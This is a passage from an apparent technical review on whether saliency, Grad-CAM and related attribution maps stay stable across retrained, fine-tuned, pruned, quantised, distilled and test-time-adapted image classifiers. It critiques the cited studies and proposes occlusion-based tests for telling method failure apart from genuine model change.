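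Conclusions drawn from many maps can be more stable than the individual maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks regions of the image by their attribution scores and correlates the rankings of differently trained models. These correlations stayed stable when ResNet50 and InceptionV3 were trained with new seeds, although single maps can vary. *CASE* (2025) retrained DenseNet-201 with five seeds and ranked attribution methods by how much their maps change with the class they explain, and the ranking was the same across seeds. Switching from the last convolutional layer to the normalisation layer after it changed the results markedly, so the choice of layer mattered more than the seed in that test.

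All of these networks are convolutional. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and process one vector per patch. Woerl and colleagues left them to future work, but Wang and colleagues briefly tested 100 transformers at each of four sizes on CIFAR-10. Larger transformers again had more similar input gradients, but the gradients were far more scattered than those of convolutional networks, so agreement between retrained transformers is likely to be lower.

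There is no settled way to compute Grad-CAM on transformers. The formula needs channels and a grid of positions, which a convolutional layer has. In a transformer, the tester has to choose which internal values to use as feature maps and how to average their gradients. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close variant to such models, and only 26 justified their version or cited work that did. Two groups could therefore retrain the same transformer and both report the stability of "Grad-CAM" while measuring different methods.

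## What comparisons of fine-tuned, compressed and perturbed models found

Fine-tuned, compressed and perturbed models usually start from the original model's weights, so they fit the theory's assumption of small weight changes better than retrained networks do. But few studies report how much the new model's outputs differ from the original's. Most report only the change in accuracy or AUC, which is a rough substitute. By that measure, adding slight noise to the weights changes a model least, and distillation is among the methods that change it most.

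### Noise on the weights

Few studies have directly measured the effect of weight noise. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, at ten levels from $\sigma=0.000001$ to $\sigma=0.5$, and measured how much the maps varied between noisy copies. For input gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and two other methods, the variance grew in proportion to $\sigma^2$ at every level, so ten times as much noise changed the maps about ten times as much.

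This seems to contradict the prediction that gradient maps in ReLU networks change with the square root of the weight change. But Chiaburu and colleagues added noise only to the last layer. If that layer computes a logit $\sum_k v_kh_k(x)$ from the activations $h_k$, noise $\varepsilon_k$ on its weights changes the gradient by

$$\sum_k\varepsilon_k\nabla h_k(x),$$

which is exactly proportional to the noise. All the ReLUs come before this layer, so none of them can switch on or off. The situation resembles the linear function that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses as an illustration, where the gradient consists of the weights themselves and any change in them shows up unaltered in the map.

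The same network did show signs of jumps when the researchers added noise to the images. Below a certain noise level, the variance of the gradient maps stopped shrinking, and this plateau disappeared when they removed the ReLUs. Weight noise in earlier layers might cause similar jumps, but the experiment does not show whether it does. It also used only ten images and did not include Grad-CAM.

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) provides indirect evidence about earlier layers, using tabular data. The experiment added noise to the first layer's biases, at levels that left accuracy roughly constant. Averaging the explanations from 20 noisy copies of each model raised the similarity between different models' explanations from about 0.62 to 0.74. The noisy copies of a model must have had different explanations, because averaging identical ones would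 have changed nothing.

There seems to be no published comparison of saliency maps and Grad-CAM when noise is added to the weights of all layers at several noise levels. The prediction that Grad-CAM changes less than saliency maps for near pairs is therefore based on the theory and on results for retrained networks. Results for other kinds of near pairs give some idea of how much Grad-CAM maps change, but not whether saliency maps change more.

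### Adapting a model during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model to new images without labels, for example when a hospital changes its scanner. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, compared 16 such methods and an unadapted control on microscope images of lymph nodes and bowel tissue. Their main attribution method was integrated gradients. They summarised six similarity measures in one index, which is 1 for an unchanged map.

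The adaptation method Tent updates only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers. It changed AUC by only 0.001 on average across all five networks, but the index fell to 0.895 for ResNet-50 and 0.482 for EfficientNet-B3. Another method, BN-Adapt, replaces the stored means and variances in batch normalisation with those of the new images and leaves the learned weights unchanged. The average AUC fell by 0.016, and the index fell to 0.633 for ResNet-50 and 0.479 for EfficientNet-B3.

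The control scored exactly 1, as it should, but interpreting lower scores also requires knowing what unrelated maps would score. They would score above zero, because the index converts a rank correlation of zero to 0.5, and the brightest 20% of two unrelated maps have an average IoU of about 0.11. A score of 0.48 could therefore mean that the maps have little in common.

The three transformers in the study all scored at least 0.98. The researchers froze nearly all of their weights and adapted only the final normalisation blocks and the last layer, so these scores don't show that transformers have more stable maps.

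The maps changed more with more adaptation, but not in proportion. The index was 0.890 after 1 Tent step, 0.883 after 2, 0.875 after 4 and 0.864 after 8. Taking eight steps instead of one increased the distance from a perfect score of 1 by only about a quarter, from 0.110 to 0.136.

T3A, which replaces the templates the last layer uses to recognise each class, produced the strangest result. AUC fell by 0.134, but the index stayed at 1.000. New templates change the class scores, so the integrated gradients of those scores would normally change too. The perfect index suggests that the software computed the maps from the original network, without the new templates. A tester who sees such a result can check whether the map explains the score the deployed model uses.

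### Rounding the weights

Rounding weights is the closest available substitute for adding random noise to all layers. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) fine-tuned five convolutional networks to tell pizza from steak and, separately, bikes from bicycles, then rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the Pearson correlation between the Grad-CAM maps before and after rounding varied widely.

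| Network | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 |

Rabbi and colleagues attribute EfficientNet-B0's poor result to compound scaling, a rule for enlarging a network's depth, width and image size together. This can't be the reason, because B0 is the base model that the rule enlarges to produce the larger versions. A more plausible cause is depthwise convolution, which EfficientNet and MobileNet both use. It processes each channel separately, often with just nine weights. The rounding procedure in this study sets each weight partly to offset earlier rounding errors, and it can offset much less with nine weights than with the thousands in an ordinary convolution.

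If the range of weights stays the same, the allowed values are 17 times as far apart with 4 bits as with 8. The change in the maps can also be measured as a distance. When each map is scaled to have a mean of zero and a length of 1, two maps with correlation $r$ are $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ apart. From 8 to 4 bits, this distance rises from 0.49 to 0.75 for ResNet18 and from 0.19 to 0.29 for VGG19, about 1.5-fold in both cases. Even if the distance grew only with the square root of the spacing between allowed values, it would rise about fourfold. The actual rise may be smaller because the rounding procedure offsets many of the errors.

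For DenseNet161, the number of bits hardly seems to matter. The maps of its 8-bit and 4-bit versions have a correlation of 0.995 with each other, higher than either version's correlation with the original model's maps. Most of what changed the maps must therefore be common to both rounded versions.

The average also hides large differences between images. DenseNet161's 8-bit correlations have a mean of 0.977 and a standard deviation of 0.147, roughly what would result if 98% of images had a correlation of 1 and 2% had a correlation near 0. So most maps probably hardly changed and a few changed completely, as one would expect if small weight changes caused occasional jumps.

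Some of those few may be images whose predicted label changed. When the original network was right and the rounded one was wrong, their maps had an average correlation of −0.63 to −0.05, depending on the network, dataset and precision. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the rounded networks had switched to different evidence. That follows only if both maps explained the same class. If they explained different classes, they could be nearly opposite even if the network had barely changed, because evidence for one class, such as pizza, tends to be evidence against another, such as steak.

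Rabbi and colleagues also removed regions from each image in order of brightness on the map, then restored them in the same order to a blurred copy, and recorded the network's confidence. The maps scored about as well after rounding as before, and those for EfficientNet-B0 scored better. Its old and new maps therefore both picked out regions that affected the prediction, but the regions differed, and this test alone would not have revealed that.

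DenseNet161's maps were stable under rounding, but they were the least stable among six networks when Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained only the heads.

### Pruning

Pruning can remove most of a network's weights with little effect on Grad-CAM. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020), Park, Yang and colleagues pruned an ImageNet classifier and then trained it further to recover its accuracy. With 60% of the weights removed, accuracy fell from 73.37% to 73.31%, and the Grad-CAM maps had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the unpruned network's. With 90% removed, accuracy was 70.38% and the similarity was 0.925.

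The maps changed more on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. The researchers removed a fifth of the remaining weights in each of 16 rounds, which left about 3%. Mean average precision (mAP), a measure of how well the model's scores identify the images that contain each class, fell from 91.8% to 87.4%. The similarity to the original maps was 0.790.

Park and colleagues suggest that ImageNet is easier because most of its photographs have one main object in the centre. But centred objects would also make the maps of unrelated photographs more similar, so we can't tell how good a score of 0.975 is without a reference score from different images.

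On Pascal VOC, the maps appear to have become worse as well as different. Among images that each network classified correctly, the brightest point of the map lay on the object 80.2% of the time before pruning and 75.4% afterwards. Park and colleagues think that compression forces a network to rely on shortcuts, but their comparison doesn't show whether that caused the drop.

Two studies measured whether pruning made gradient maps more concentrated. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), both input gradients and integrated gradients became more concentrated, and most of the change came from removing the first 10% to 20% of the weights. *Smaller is Better* (2025), which tested vision models for vehicles, reports that the maps looked clearer after pruning but weren't necessarily more concentrated. Neither result shows whether the bright areas stayed in the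 same place.

### Fine-tuning chest X-ray classifiers

Elangovan and Ting studied how fine-tuning changes the maps of three networks that sort chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They compared each network's maps from before fine-tuning (epoch 8) and after it (epoch 19), using the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both times.

They used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient if that gradient is positive, and Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of each channel's gradients with a weighted one. The overlap in the table is the intersection over union (IoU) of the regions brighter than 0.2 on maps scaled from 0 to 1. F1 is a classification score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

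| | InceptionV3 | DenseNet201 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, overlap | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.519 |
| LayerCAM, Pearson correlation | 0.220 | 0.368 | 0.403 |
| Grad-CAM++, overlap | 0.643 | 0.690 | 0.383 |
| Grad-CAM++, Pearson correlation | 0.386 | 0.345 | 0.506 |
| F1 at epoch 8 | 0.767 | 0.935 | 0.911 |
| F1 at epoch 19 | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.959 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 has the most stable LayerCAM maps and DenseNet201 has the most stable Grad-CAM++ maps. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of model and attribution method, and that researchers should test at least two methods before calling a model's explanations stable.

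The reversal looks weaker in the per-class results. The averages give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis counts for 52.8% of the result. InceptionV3's LayerCAM overlap for tuberculosis is 0.775, against 0.617 for DenseNet201. After weighting, that gap contributes 0.083 in InceptionV3's favor, more than its overall lead of 0.078. Without the class weights, the lead shrinks to about 0.02, which Elangovan and Ting rate as negligible. These two networks rank in the same order with both attribution methods in four of the five classes, all except pneumonia. ResNet50V2 ranks last in every class with both methods.

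The choice of method matters for InceptionV3. For COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap is 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's is about 0.82 with both.

The choice of similarity measure matters even more. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap with both methods but the highest correlation. InceptionV3's LayerCAM maps have the highest overlap and the lowest correlation. Two invented pairs of maps show that a threshold of 0.2 can produce this pattern.

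| First map | Second map | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

In the first pair, the bright spot moves to another cell, but the same four cells stay above 0.2. In the second, the bright spot stays in the same cell, but two dim cells rise above 0.2. ResNet50V2's maps spread out more after fine-tuning, as in the second pair, which may explain part of its low overlap.

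A low threshold also makes chance overlap more likely. If two unrelated maps each highlight a share $q$ of the image, their expected IoU is about $q/(2-q)$, so maps that each highlight 87% of the image would reach InceptionV3's 0.777 by chance. The average size of the highlighted regions would show how much of the overlap is due to chance. Coarse maps also tend to look more similar, and InceptionV3's are the coarsest, with 5 by 5 positions for images of this size, compared with 7 by 7 for the other two networks.

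Fine-tuning all layers also produces a larger difference in weights than the near pairs in the theory have. By epoch 19, each network had taken about 3,300 fine-tuning steps. In each step, the optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, here 0.00001. A weight would move by about 0.0006 in total if the steps went in random directions, and by 0.033 if they all went the same way. For a typical weight of 0.05, that is 1% to 66% of its size.

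The networks' performance also changed by very different amounts. DenseNet201 and ResNet50V2 hardly improved in AUC, while InceptionV3's F1 rose by almost 20 points, yet InceptionV3 had the highest LayerCAM overlap. The paper's main text reports AUCs of about 0.97 for all three networks at epoch 8, but its detailed results list 0.995 for DenseNet201 and 0.993 for ResNet50V2.

Elangovan and Ting tested neither plain Grad-CAM nor input gradients, so their results say nothing direct about how these two methods compare.

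### Distillation

Park and colleagues also distilled their Pascal VOC network into three smaller students, with a half, a quarter and an eighth of the channels in each layer. As the students got smaller, their mAP fell and their Grad-CAM maps resembled the teacher's less. The map's brightest point lay on the object in 72.0%, 68.9% and 67.3% of correctly classified images, from the largest student to the smallest, compared with 80.2% for the teacher.

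The teacher started from weights trained on ImageNet, while the students started from random weights and were trained only on the much smaller Pascal VOC. Some of the loss in both mAP and map quality could therefore come from the lack of pretraining rather than from model size.

Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained small MobileNetV3 networks (students) to imitate a ResNet-50 (the teacher) on 50 ImageNet classes. As a control, they trained students of the same size on the correct labels alone. All reached roughly the teacher's accuracy of 81.5%. They measured whether the students' maps highlighted the object and the regions that affected the prediction, but didn't compare these maps with the teacher's. Students trained on labels alone generally scored best, so imitation itself may have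 made the maps worse. This conclusion is tentative because the study used only one teacher and one student architecture.

They also found that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave very similar results, while Grad-CAM++ scored lower and varied more. For the X-ray classifiers, plain Grad-CAM maps might therefore have changed less than the Grad-CAM++ maps did.

### Do the maps change in step with the outputs?

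The table orders the comparisons by how much performance changed. It leaves out rounding, which reduced accuracy only marginally. The studies use different similarity measures, so values can be compared only within a study.

| Pair | Change in performance, in points | Similarity of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned by 60%, ImageNet | Accuracy −0.1 | Cosine 0.975 |
| Tent, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3 | AUC +0.1 (average of five networks) | Index 0.895 and 0.482 |
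| Fine-tuned DenseNet201 | F1 +0.6 | Overlap 0.699 and 0.690 |
| BN-Adapt, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3 | AUC −1.6 (average of five networks) | Index 0.633 and 0.479 |
| Pruned by 90%, ImageNet | Accuracy −3.0 | Cosine 0.925 |
| Pruned by 97%, Pascal VOC | mAP −4.4 | Cosine 0.790 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet50V2 | F1 +4.8 | Overlap 0.519 and 0.383 |
| Distilled, half the channels | mAP −8.1 | Cosine 0.705 |
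| Distilled, a quarter of the channels | mAP −10.5 | Cosine 0.650 |
| T3A, all five networks | AUC −13.4 | Index 1.000 |
| Distilled, an eighth of the channels | mAP −14.9 | Cosine 0.563 |
| Fine-tuned InceptionV3 | F1 +19.8 | Overlap 0.777 and 0.643 |

In Park and colleagues' experiments, the maps change more as performance falls, but less than proportionally. On Pascal VOC, the smallest student loses 3.4 times as much mAP as the pruned network, but the cosine similarity for its maps is only 2.1 times as far below 1. In the other studies, the size of the performance change poorly predicts how much the maps change.

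Which layers change seems to affect the maps more than how much the outputs change. BN-Adapt alters the normalisation throughout a convolutional network, and the maps change a great deal while AUC barely changes. If only the layers near the output change, the maps can stay similar even when the outputs differ. Binder and colleagues gave VGG-16 random weights from layer 12 to the output, which makes its predictions useless, but its LRP maps still partly resembled the originals. A tester who compares two versions of a model should therefore record which layers differ as well as the gap between their outputs.

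## Reading a failed test: the method, the model or the requirement

When two models get different maps, the attribution method may have failed, the models may use different evidence, or it may be wrong to require matching maps. Most comparisons of retrained and fine-tuned models measured how much the maps changed. To find out why, a tester has to run both models a few more times.

### A decision procedure

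Suppose that a rerun reproduces each map and that all settings match.

1. Apply the method to an exact rewrite of one model. If the map changes by more than rounding error, the method is at fault, because the function hasn't changed.
2. If the map changes only within the near pair, cover regions of the image one at a time and record how far the class score falls in each model.
3. If the score falls by similar amounts in both models, the method has probably magnified a small difference between them.
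4. If it falls by different amounts, the models rely on different evidence, and the maps may be right to differ. Check whether each map matches the falls in its own model.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) contains an example of failure at step 1. In its test networks, each classifier is connected to only one part of the image. Inserting an extra linear layer leaves the function unchanged. But LRP with the $z^+$ rule, which passes scores back only along positive contributions, then assigns most of the score to the disconnected parts.

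An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is $a$, and $b$ is a feature the output doesn't depend on. The rewritten network computes $u=a+99b$ and $v=99b$, then outputs $u-v$, which is still $a$. If $a=b=1$, then $u=100$, $v=99$ and the output is 1. The rule excludes $v$ because its contribution is negative, assigns the whole score to $u$, and splits that score between $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 1 to 99. So $b$ gets 0.99, although changing it has no effect on the output. The gradient with respect to $b$ is 99 − 99 = 0.

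A method can fail on one rewrite without causing the difference between the maps in a near pair. For example, folding batch normalisation can change a Grad-CAM map, but it can't explain why the maps from the hospital's two X-ray classifiers differ if the hospital hasn't folded it in either one. The tester should still go on to step 2.

### One map, two diagnoses

Suppose fine-tuning changes the X-ray classifier's pneumonia probability for an image from 0.90 to 0.91, and the area highlighted by the heatmap moves from the lungs to a corner that contains a metal marker. This would be alarming, because Watson and colleagues describe pneumonia models that detected such markers. The markers revealed which hospital an X-ray came from, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

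The invented numbers below are for two possible updates, A and B, that produce the same new heatmap. A drop is how much the pneumonia probability falls when the tester covers a region.

| Region | Drop, original | Drop, update A | Drop, update B | Map, original | Map, either update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Right lung | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
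| Heart | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Corner with marker | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The old and new maps have a Pearson correlation of −0.51. If the hospital has update A, each drop in probability is within 0.01 of the original classifier's, so the classifier still relies on the lungs and the new map is misleading. The new map's correlation with the drops is −0.47. If the hospital has update B, covering the marker halves the probability, while covering either lung hardly changes it. The new map's correlation with these drops is 0.98, so the map is right and the classifier needs attention.

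A real test would use more regions, such as the 49 blocks that match a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid. Each image then takes 50 runs per model, including one with nothing covered. For 500 images, that makes 25,000 runs per model, which take just over four minutes at 100 images per second.

The tester also needs to decide how close drops must be to count as similar. One option is to cover the regions first with grey and then with a blurred copy of the image. If changing the fill alters one model's drops more than switching models does, the difference between the models is too small to interpret.

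Covering one region at a time can miss a difference between two models when the evidence is redundant. Suppose the evidence in three regions, $L$, $R$ and $C$, is 1 when the region is visible and 0 when it is covered. One model computes $\min(1,L+R)$ and the other $\min(1,L+C)$. Covering any single region changes neither output, because each model still has at least one source of evidence. Covering $L$ and $R$ together lowers the first output to 0 and leaves the second at 1. If both models show small drops everywhere despite a confident prediction, the tester should also cover pairs of regions.

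Saying that a saliency map "magnified" the difference between two models can be misleading, because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, and covering a region is a large change. Two models can respond alike when the lungs are covered and still have different gradients at individual pixels. Each saliency map then shows its model's gradients correctly, but it would be a mistake to read either one as a map of the regions that the diagnosis depends on.

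### What three studies blame

Watson and colleagues found that retrained networks had easily distinguishable maps, and they think the networks themselves are the cause. To rule out the attribution methods, they measured the quality of the explanations using measures such as infidelity (how well the scores predict the change in output when the input changes) and sensitivity (how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly). Across their experiments, consistency between models was only weakly correlated with infidelity (0.4) and sensitivity (−0.3). They conclude that if the explanations are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the trained models.

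Most of the argument depends on the condition that the explanations were of high quality. A weak correlation between quality and consistency doesn't show that they were, since it could also arise if all the explanations were poor. Watson and colleagues also point out that the networks' middle layers differed, and say the explanations differ because explanations take the whole model into account. But integrated gradients and exact Shapley values depend only on the function a network computes, so different middle layers can't change them unless that function differs too.

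If integrated gradients gives two networks different maps under the same settings, we can conclude without any experiment that the networks compute different functions. We can't conclude how different the functions are. Update A also computes a different function from the original, but its responses to covered regions are nearly the same. Different Grad-CAM maps don't even show that the functions differ, because Grad-CAM can produce different maps for identical functions.

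Woerl and colleagues think that saliency methods tend to describe the model more than the phenomenon it has learned about. Even methods that depend only on the function a network computes, and not on how it is implemented, give different maps for networks with different starting weights, because those weights influence which function a network learns. In their view, this variation means that the maps must sometimes be incomplete, but not that they are wrong.

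How much this matters depends on what the map is for. A hospital checking its own classifier wants to know which features that classifier uses, so it doesn't matter that another training run would have produced one that uses different features. But a researcher might train a classifier on tissue samples to learn which features predict tumour growth. If the map for an equally accurate classifier highlights other features, one map can't give a full account of the biology. Watson and colleagues want medical models to learn the causes of disease, so they treat this disagreement as a defect of the models. Woerl and colleagues treat it as a limit on what we can learn from one model.

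Elangovan and Ting argue that stability is a property of the model and the attribution method together. They compare claiming stability without naming the method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test. They recommend that studies use attribution methods with different mathematical foundations, and that regulators require the attribution method to be specified for medical devices.

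Using two methods is a sound rule for reporting results, but it won't necessarily reveal why the maps changed. Elangovan and Ting used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ in their experiment. Both methods use feature maps from inside the network, so they could agree and both be misleading. As Elangovan and Ting accept, the methods could also disagree because they measure different things.

Their explanation also goes beyond their evidence. They attribute the changes in the maps to a reorganisation of the networks' internal representations, because they kept only correctly classified X-rays. This filter rules out changes in the predicted label, but not changes in the probabilities or a method that magnifies small differences. Covering regions of the same X-rays would have helped separate these possibilities.

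"Covering the left lung lowers the probability by 0.40" is a fact about the model's output, whether or not one accepts it as an explanation. Elangovan and Ting could object that occlusion is also an attribution method and so isn't a neutral test, and its result does depend on which regions are covered and what fills them. But if the two models give similar outputs on both the covered and uncovered images, the drops will also be similar, which isn't guaranteed for Grad-CAM maps.

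### Should the implementation matter?

All this assumes that a map should depend only on the function the model computes. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this assumption by warning that a method that violates it may respond to unimportant aspects of a model. Others think an explanation should use the model's internal structure. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents LRP's use of this structure as a strength. LRP also takes little compute, and because it doesn't rely on gradients, it avoids their discontinuities and the noise-like pattern they take on in deep networks.

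Discontinuities matter because developers compare near pairs far more often than exact rewrites, and input gradients can change abruptly between near pairs. A method that breaks the axiom but changes smoothly might be more useful to them. This is also the best argument for Grad-CAM with a simple classifier head.

A method that uses the structure can still describe it unfaithfully. *When Explanations Lie* applied randomisation tests to eight methods that modify backpropagation, including LRP, and all except DeepLIFT failed. The $z^+$ rule in the example above has a similar weakness. The unit $u$ depends on $b$, so a description of how the network computes should mention $b$. But it should also mention that $v$ cancels the effect, and the rule leaves that out.

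The implementation clearly matters for some questions. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some networks sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10, while others count and look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva hard-coded six such algorithms and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate.

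They then compared the networks' internal activations. Their score, congruity, is high if you can't tell from these activations which of two networks a variant came from. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. So networks can do the same task almost equally well in recognisably different ways, and someone who wants to know how a network works needs an explanation that distinguishes between those ways.

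A pixel map can't explain how a model computes its output, even if the map changes when the computation does. Suppose a sorting network and a counting network gave the same output for every list. Their input maps could differ, but nothing in the maps would show that one of the networks sorts.

Even methods designed to describe a network's mechanism can give more than one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also tested two different algorithms as descriptions of the network. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network's activations.

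Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. We could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it, or we could adopt stricter criteria. Either way, "how the network computes" doesn't yet specify a single answer that a map should match.

Explanations of mechanisms need their own invariance requirement. Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They generate variants of a network by changing parts that don't contribute to the behaviour in question, and expect the interpretation to still hold. This suggests a weaker axiom for maps, that two networks should have matching maps if they compute the same function in the same way.

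Grad-CAM would do better under this axiom but still not pass. Folding batch normalisation into a convolution can change the heatmap, though few people would say it gives the network a new way of recognising pneumonia. The example from You and colleagues, who regrouped a product of three inputs, is more debatable. The network that computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ has an intermediate value $x_1x_2$ that the other network lacks, so one could call these different mechanisms. But the change in AttnLRP's scores would then reflect a difference in intermediate steps, and it would still mislead a user who wants to know how much each input matters.

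The main defense of the original axiom is that attribution concerns how much each input matters, and that explaining how the network reaches its output requires a different kind of explanation.

The original axiom is also limited because it applies only to models whose outputs are equal on every possible input. There are about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per colour, and nearly all of them look like coloured noise. Two classifiers could agree on every X-ray that a hospital will ever take but disagree on some of that noise. The axiom wouldn't apply to them, so a method could give them entirely different maps without violating it, which makes the axiom less useful to the hospital.

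Some of the unrealistic images affect the maps. Shapley values depend on covered images, and integrated gradients with a black baseline depend on darkened ones. For integrated gradients, the tester should therefore compare the two models' outputs along the path from the baseline to the image.

### Stable maps of regions the network cannot use

A map can pass every comparison and still be incorrect. Elangovan and Ting note that their measures quantify consistency, not clinical correctness, and suggest adding radiologists' annotations. Comparing a map with these annotations would show whether it marks the disease, but not whether the classifier used the marked area. If the classifier relies on the metal marker, its map should disagree with the radiologist's annotations.

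Directly testing whether a map describes the model requires a network with a known blind spot. For *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (IJCAI 2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet with some weights after the last convolution fixed at zero, so that the lowest 54 of the image's 224 rows could not affect the output. The correct class was still among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

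They then built images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind part. They measured how much of a map lay in the blind part by dividing the square root of the summed squared brightness there by the same quantity for the whole map. The correct score is 0%, and a uniformly bright map would score about 49%.

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
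| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Grad-CAM fails here because it averages each channel's gradient over all positions. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 in the visible part and 4 in the blind part, with gradients of 1 and 0. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives (1, 2) and the blind part looks brighter. HiResCAM doesn't average the gradients, so it gives (2, 0).

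This error can be stable. If fine-tuning changes the gradient in the visible part from 1 to 1.02, Grad-CAM gives (1.02, 2.04), which rescales to the same map as before. A near-pair test would give that map the highest possible score. The randomisation test, which Grad-CAM passes, wouldn't reveal the error either. Covering the blind part would reveal it, because the model's output doesn't drop at all.

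The result doesn't apply equally to all networks. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) reviews medical studies and concludes that Grad-CAM can highlight incorrect locations in networks that end in more than one fully connected layer. According to the paper, this risk is absent when a network has global average pooling and one final layer, and Grad-CAM reads the last convolutional layer, because averaging the gradients then loses nothing. The heatmap can still be misplaced if the network has shifted its feature maps.

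Someone can also deliberately alter a model's weights to make its maps unreliable, so a developer's maps are weak evidence if there is reason to doubt the developer.

### What a score implies about the model

Methods that satisfy implementation invariance can also mislead. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

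With a single pixel, completeness makes the score equal to the change in output from the baseline. In each row below, the baseline is 0, the actual value is 1, and straight lines connect the outputs.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of a slight increase near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $G$ | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
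| $H$ | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

$F$ and $G$ have the same score but respond in opposite ways. $F$ and $H$ are identical between 0.8 and 1 but have different scores. So comparing two models' maps doesn't establish whether the models behave alike near the image. The plain gradient just below 1 is 1 for $F$ and $H$ and −1 for $G$, which is right in all three cases.

The general theorem concerns a user who has to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an image, for example that brightening a pixel raises the output or that it lowers it. The user sees only the scores. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

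$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof uses models like $F$ and $G$ that behave differently near the image but have equal scores. It requires a class of models flexible enough to contain them, as neural networks are, and a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the image.

This is a worst-case result, so the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but were also close to guessing on images. The image tests looked at single pixels, which usually have little influence, so scores for whole regions could still be more informative. Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover Grad-CAM.

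*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem relies on complicated functions. It proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. These results favour covering whole regions over scoring pixels one by one.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. One of their examples is whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output. If the output can't change by more than the input does, about 20,000 runs give an over 90% chance of detecting an effect larger than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. Covering the watermark takes only one extra run, but it tests only that change.

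## Making explanations more stable across models

When an exact rewrite changes a map, the tester can usually fix this easily by changing how the software computes the map. Differences between maps within a near pair are harder to fix. Most remedies average over many models or images, which takes more computation and can hide real differences between the models.

### Converting networks to a standard form

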